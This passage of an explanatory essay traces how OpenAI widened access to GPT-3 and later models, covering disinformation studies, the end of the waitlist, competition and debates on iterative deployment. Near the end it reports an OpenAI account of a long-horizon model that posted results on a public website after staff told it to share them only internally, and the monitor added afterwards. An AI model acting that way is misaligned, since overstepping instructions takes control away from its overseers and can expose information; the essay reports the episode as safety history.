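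Longer articles were harder for GPT-3. The researchers gave it headlines from three newspapers and used their own classifier to judge whether each article it wrote matched the newspaper's style. Only 52% of the articles written from *New York Times* headlines did, according to an interview on CSET's website. The results improved a lot when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for the task, which anyone could do because OpenAI had published its weights.

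In the survey, respondents read short messages about withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan or imposing sanctions on China. After they read five messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed the sanctions doubled. If few opposed them to begin with, relatively few people may have changed their minds. The result also doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that GPT-3 could not really dupe people and that the coverage confused potential harm with actual harm. Later evidence weakens the first claim. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which Americans read either propaganda from covert foreign campaigns or GPT-3's articles on the same six topics. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the propaganda. The second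 claim still holds, because an experiment can't show how often anyone used GPT-3 this way.

The Middlebury researchers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme, and CSET also had permission. Their studies measured what the model could write. They did not test whether OpenAI would have caught a stranger doing the same thing, which is a more basic limit on what they can show about the end of the waitlist. McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and were more worried about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards, but they wrote this in September 2020, when the waitlist was one of those measures.

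Drew Lohn, one of the CSET researchers, thought it would be difficult to filter what people created once they had access. CSET advised targeting the fake accounts that spread disinformation rather than relying on identifying who or what wrote the text. OpenAI could do little of this itself because it could see the text GPT-3 produced but usually not where it went next.

A direct test would have been to let outsiders try to misuse the API without warning OpenAI's monitoring staff, then count how many of them the staff caught and how quickly. OpenAI reported no such test in its announcement or its review.

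### The end of production review

OpenAI ended production review less than a year after it removed the waitlist. According to the changelog for its usage policies, from 25 October 2022 developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. From 9 November, they no longer had to register their applications at all, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring.

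OpenAI said it expected the change to prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In March 2023, the company's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited better automated monitoring for the change. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that OpenAI also said it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications during vetting. The high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the review was mostly a formality or whether it worked by discouraging people with bad proposals from applying or getting them to fix a design before they submitted it.

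OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for a few uses. Under its policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need approval for national security work, law enforcement work, and services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. The company had worried about that kind of open-ended use in 2020.

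## How observers read the decision in 2021 and since

Most published comment on the end of the waitlist came in short news reports within about a day, and much of it repeated OpenAI's announcement. For example, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reported the company's explanation that new safety features had made the move possible.

Some reports got basic facts wrong. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) referred to people "wishing to download and use" the API, although there was no model to download. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* applied the "too dangerous" label from the GPT-2 episode to GPT-3 and dated the tool to 2015. IT Pro also said it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review developers' projects, although OpenAI had answered this in its announcement.

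### Confidence, commerce and the meaning of "open"

Axios took the decision as a sign that OpenAI believed GPT-3 was safe enough, and easy enough to monitor, for wider use. It also described the decision as another step in OpenAI's shift from a nonprofit research centre to a for-profit company that licenses its products, and expected it to help the business grow. These readings are compatible, and the decision alone can't show which motive mattered more, because a company that trusts its safeguards also has a commercial reason to let more customers in. The ban on adult content is a little more informative, because OpenAI presumably lost some paying customers by refusing a use it couldn't police.

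Peter Welinder, who had argued for starting while the stakes were low, described this to Axios as "solving AI safety in practice". He also told AIwire that OpenAI wanted to learn how people could use its technology. OpenAI had said in its announcement that better safeguards made wider access possible, and Welinder was saying that wider access would also produce better safeguards.

AIwire published the most detailed outside comment, from three technology analysts. Bill Weinberg, an open source strategist, called the end of the waitlist "a huge step in the right direction" and a sign that OpenAI was confident in its model and its ability to compete. He also said that GPT-3 was not open source, though OpenAI's announcement hadn't claimed it was. In his view, OpenAI had abandoned its early commitment to open source in 2019 because of worries about fake news and its move to for-profit status.

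Weinberg also thought the content rules, though laudable, would fail the standards of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. That definition doesn't allow a licence to restrict what people use the software for, so GPT-3 wouldn't qualify as open source even if OpenAI had published the weights under those rules.

A few pseudonymous commenters on the technology site Slashdot, too few to indicate general opinion, made a blunter version of this complaint under a summary of the Axios report. One thought "open" was a strange name for a project that people could not download and run themselves. Another remarked sarcastically that OpenAI just happened to take the most profitable course. A third thought OpenAI was keeping the model closed because earlier versions had attracted bad press for racism.

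James Kobielus of the data analytics consultancy TDWI praised OpenAI's support for responsible development as "impressively comprehensive", but had two complaints, according to AIwire. He wanted to know how OpenAI chose its supported countries, and who would remove a country if developers there abused the API with their government's support. He also found the ban on sexual content too broad, pointing out that censors had once banned James Joyce's *Ulysses* and D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for similar reasons.

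The third analyst, Rob Enderle, welcomed the safeguards because he feared AI could "go rogue" and do damage faster than people could respond. He also wanted OpenAI to build defensive AI systems. But the safeguards addressed misuse by people and embarrassing output, not rogue AI.

VentureBeat was more sceptical and stressed that GPT-3 still produced toxic and biased text. It cited the Middlebury and Georgetown studies, along with work suggesting that language models struggle with minority dialects, so some people have to write in "white-aligned English" to get good results.

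It also noted that Microsoft had just launched the Azure OpenAI Service, which sold businesses access to GPT-3 through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* explained that such models learn from internet text containing vulgar language, stereotypes and personal information, so business customers needed safeguards. In November 2021, a developer could start using GPT-3 through OpenAI without anyone's approval but needed an invitation to use it through Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, may simply have wanted to start a new service slowly, but it did not treat the available safeguards as a reason to admit everyone.

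### Did competition end the waitlist?

OpenAI was under more commercial pressure in November 2021 than when it launched the API. In *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, published by Last Week in AI, Stanford PhD student Andrey Kurenkov counted about half a dozen models at least as large as GPT-3 that other organisations had announced that year. They included a 204-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Naver and a 530-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and Microsoft. Most of these models were not open to the public, so developers on OpenAI's waitlist could not use them. EleutherAI's models were free to download but far smaller than GPT-3.

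The closest substitute was Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model that the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs opened to the public in August 2021. AI21 Labs advertised it with the line "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone". Anyone could sign up and generate a limited amount of text, but AI21 manually reviewed each app before it could serve large numbers of users. OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement when it removed its waitlist three months later.

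Abhishek Iyer, the founder of a text-analysis company, compared GPT-3 with AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo in a VentureBeat guest article, *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* (2021). On 157 trivia questions, Jurassic-1 Jumbo answered 55.4% correctly and GPT-3 73%, while people averaged 52%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI21, because GPT-3 had an example prompt that OpenAI had written for this kind of task and Jurassic-1 did not. Iyer called Jurassic-1 a promising substitute but noted that AI21 had nothing like OpenAI's Instruct models.

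Cohere opened its platform to all customers on 15 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement, and in some cases charged a fraction of what its rivals did, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021). On 17 November, Google Cloud (2021) announced a multi-year partnership to run Cohere's models on its chips.

The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI was responding to Cohere. OpenAI added its new content rules on 15 November, the day Cohere launched, so it must already have been preparing. It had enough time to respond to AI21's launch in August, but none of the coverage reported that it was responding to AI21 or anyone else. Weinberg's comment about OpenAI's ability to compete comes closest, but he was describing OpenAI's confidence, not its reasons. The evidence shows that OpenAI had a motive to respond to competition and that its decision coincided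 with that competition.

Competition also weakened the safety case for keeping a waitlist. Someone on OpenAI's waitlist in September 2021 could get 10,000 free tokens a day from AI21's largest model. That is probably enough to draft a daily blog like Liam Porr's, though not to run a large spam operation. Even a company that cared only about safety might have dropped its waitlist by then. The commercial and safety explanations are therefore harder to separate than either OpenAI, in its announcement, or its critics suggested.

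### DALL·E, ChatGPT and the return of open weights

OpenAI repeated the GPT-3 sequence with its image generator DALL·E, but the restricted period lasted about six months, compared with 17 months for GPT-3's waitlist. In March 2022 OpenAI gave a new version to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in April it began admitting 1,000 people a week. By September, when OpenAI ended the waitlist, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million images a day.

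OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) also gives a familiar explanation. It credits "an iterative deployment approach", meaning that OpenAI had learned from how people used the system and improved its safeguards before admitting more users. OpenAI had made its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent content and had built new ways to detect misuse. As in 2021, it gave no figures for how well these measures worked.

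ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 with no waitlist, a few weeks after OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. Its users didn't need to know how to program. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argued that its main effects had little to do with how people used it. ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. If Mowshowitz is right, an access system that checks only for misuse by individual users misses some of the largest consequences of opening a model to the public.

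All these steps gave people access to models on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released two under the name gpt-oss, almost six years after the full GPT-2. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had announced plans that April for a capable open model, "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Start-ups and developers had told OpenAI that they wanted to fine-tune models themselves, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data.

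### The 2025 argument about GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI described how its thinking had changed. It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. If progress works that way, a company gets no gradual experience with dangerous systems and can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI said it took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2.

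OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, a company can make the next system safer by learning from how people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called this principle iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and co-wrote the company's 2019 report on them. He accused OpenAI of rewriting this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

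The record from 2019 supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and published what it learned, as Brundage said, but it had not announced a plan to do so when it first withheld the model in February. OpenAI staff had also described to Toby Shevlane a wish to practise withholding work, which sounds a lot like the "practicing" in OpenAI's 2025 post. But people can want practice without expecting a sudden jump.

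Brundage worried more about how OpenAI might use this version of events. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

Mowshowitz also defended the caution over GPT-2. He argued that nobody knew in early 2019 what the full model would do in the world, and that the caution looks silly only because the model turned out to do nothing much. He supported iterative deployment for the time being, as long as OpenAI also used it to work out when to stop. He described its purpose as testing a model "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", and said this was what had happened with GPT-2. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI could not turn off the model sizes it had already published.

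Mowshowitz's distinction between open and closed iterative deployment is more helpful here. A company that keeps the weights can move faster because it has better options if something goes wrong. GPT-3 was a closed deployment, unlike GPT-2.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned whether experience with one system carries over to the next. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with small changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a single-author reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the related objection that "continuous" progress usually means progress that follows an existing trend, and a trend can be predictable without being slow or safe.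 In the post under discussion, OpenAI expected AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than the centuries since the 1500s had.

This dispute was about GPT-2 and deployment policy in general, and OpenAI's post does not mention the GPT-3 waitlist. But OpenAI's account implies that removing the waitlist in November 2021 was part of a reversal, in which the company dropped an exaggerated caution sometime after GPT-2. Brundage's account implies that the removal was the next stage of a policy of widening access in steps, which OpenAI had followed since 2019.

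OpenAI's reasoning in 2021 fits Brundage's account better. The company said it could remove the waitlist because its safeguards had improved, which implies that the waitlist had been justified until then. It did not say that it had been too careful. OpenAI did change its approach after GPT-2, but that change came in June 2020, when it began to offer access without releasing the weights.

Trager's objection is weaker against the 2021 decision than against later ones. People had already been using GPT-3 for 17 months, and the main changes in November were how many people could use it and who had checked them. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, is a much better example of what worried him, and OpenAI did use a waitlist for that jump.

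### Limited access in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to defensive work on computer security. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access, along with more than 40 others that maintain important software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. According to the article, the industry had rejected withholding models and learned to release them with safeguards, with GPT-3's API as an early example.

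The Decoder thought Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. OpenAI had feared that people would misuse GPT-2's text, but it had no comparable demonstration of harm.

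Other commentators saw a familiar publicity technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the announcement as coming "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", though it allows that the caution may be justified. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, was harsher after Anthropic opened a model of this class to the public in June, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and pushed it out the door. He noted that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

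Both sides compared the decision to GPT-2, but Anthropic's access system looks more like GPT-3's. Anthropic kept the weights, let approved organisations use the model, and planned to open models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. On 9 June it released one of them, Fable 5, to the general public and offered another, Claude Mythos 5, only to vetted partners, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic went from approved users to a public release in a few months, whereas OpenAI took 17 months to move GPT-3 from approved users to open sign-up.

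OpenAI had to restrict its own staff's use of one model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to do things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not predicted. In one case, it posted its results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It then restored limited access.

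OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and it is a good example of what a company can do while it still controls access. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, and the model itself caused the trouble. With GPT-3, OpenAI had watched for customers who misused a model that did nothing until someone sent it text.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no catch rate, and the model may not have tried the same thing in each replay. Still, the test compared how known failures were handled before and after the new safeguards, and OpenAI had reported no such comparison for GPT-3 when it ended the waitlist.
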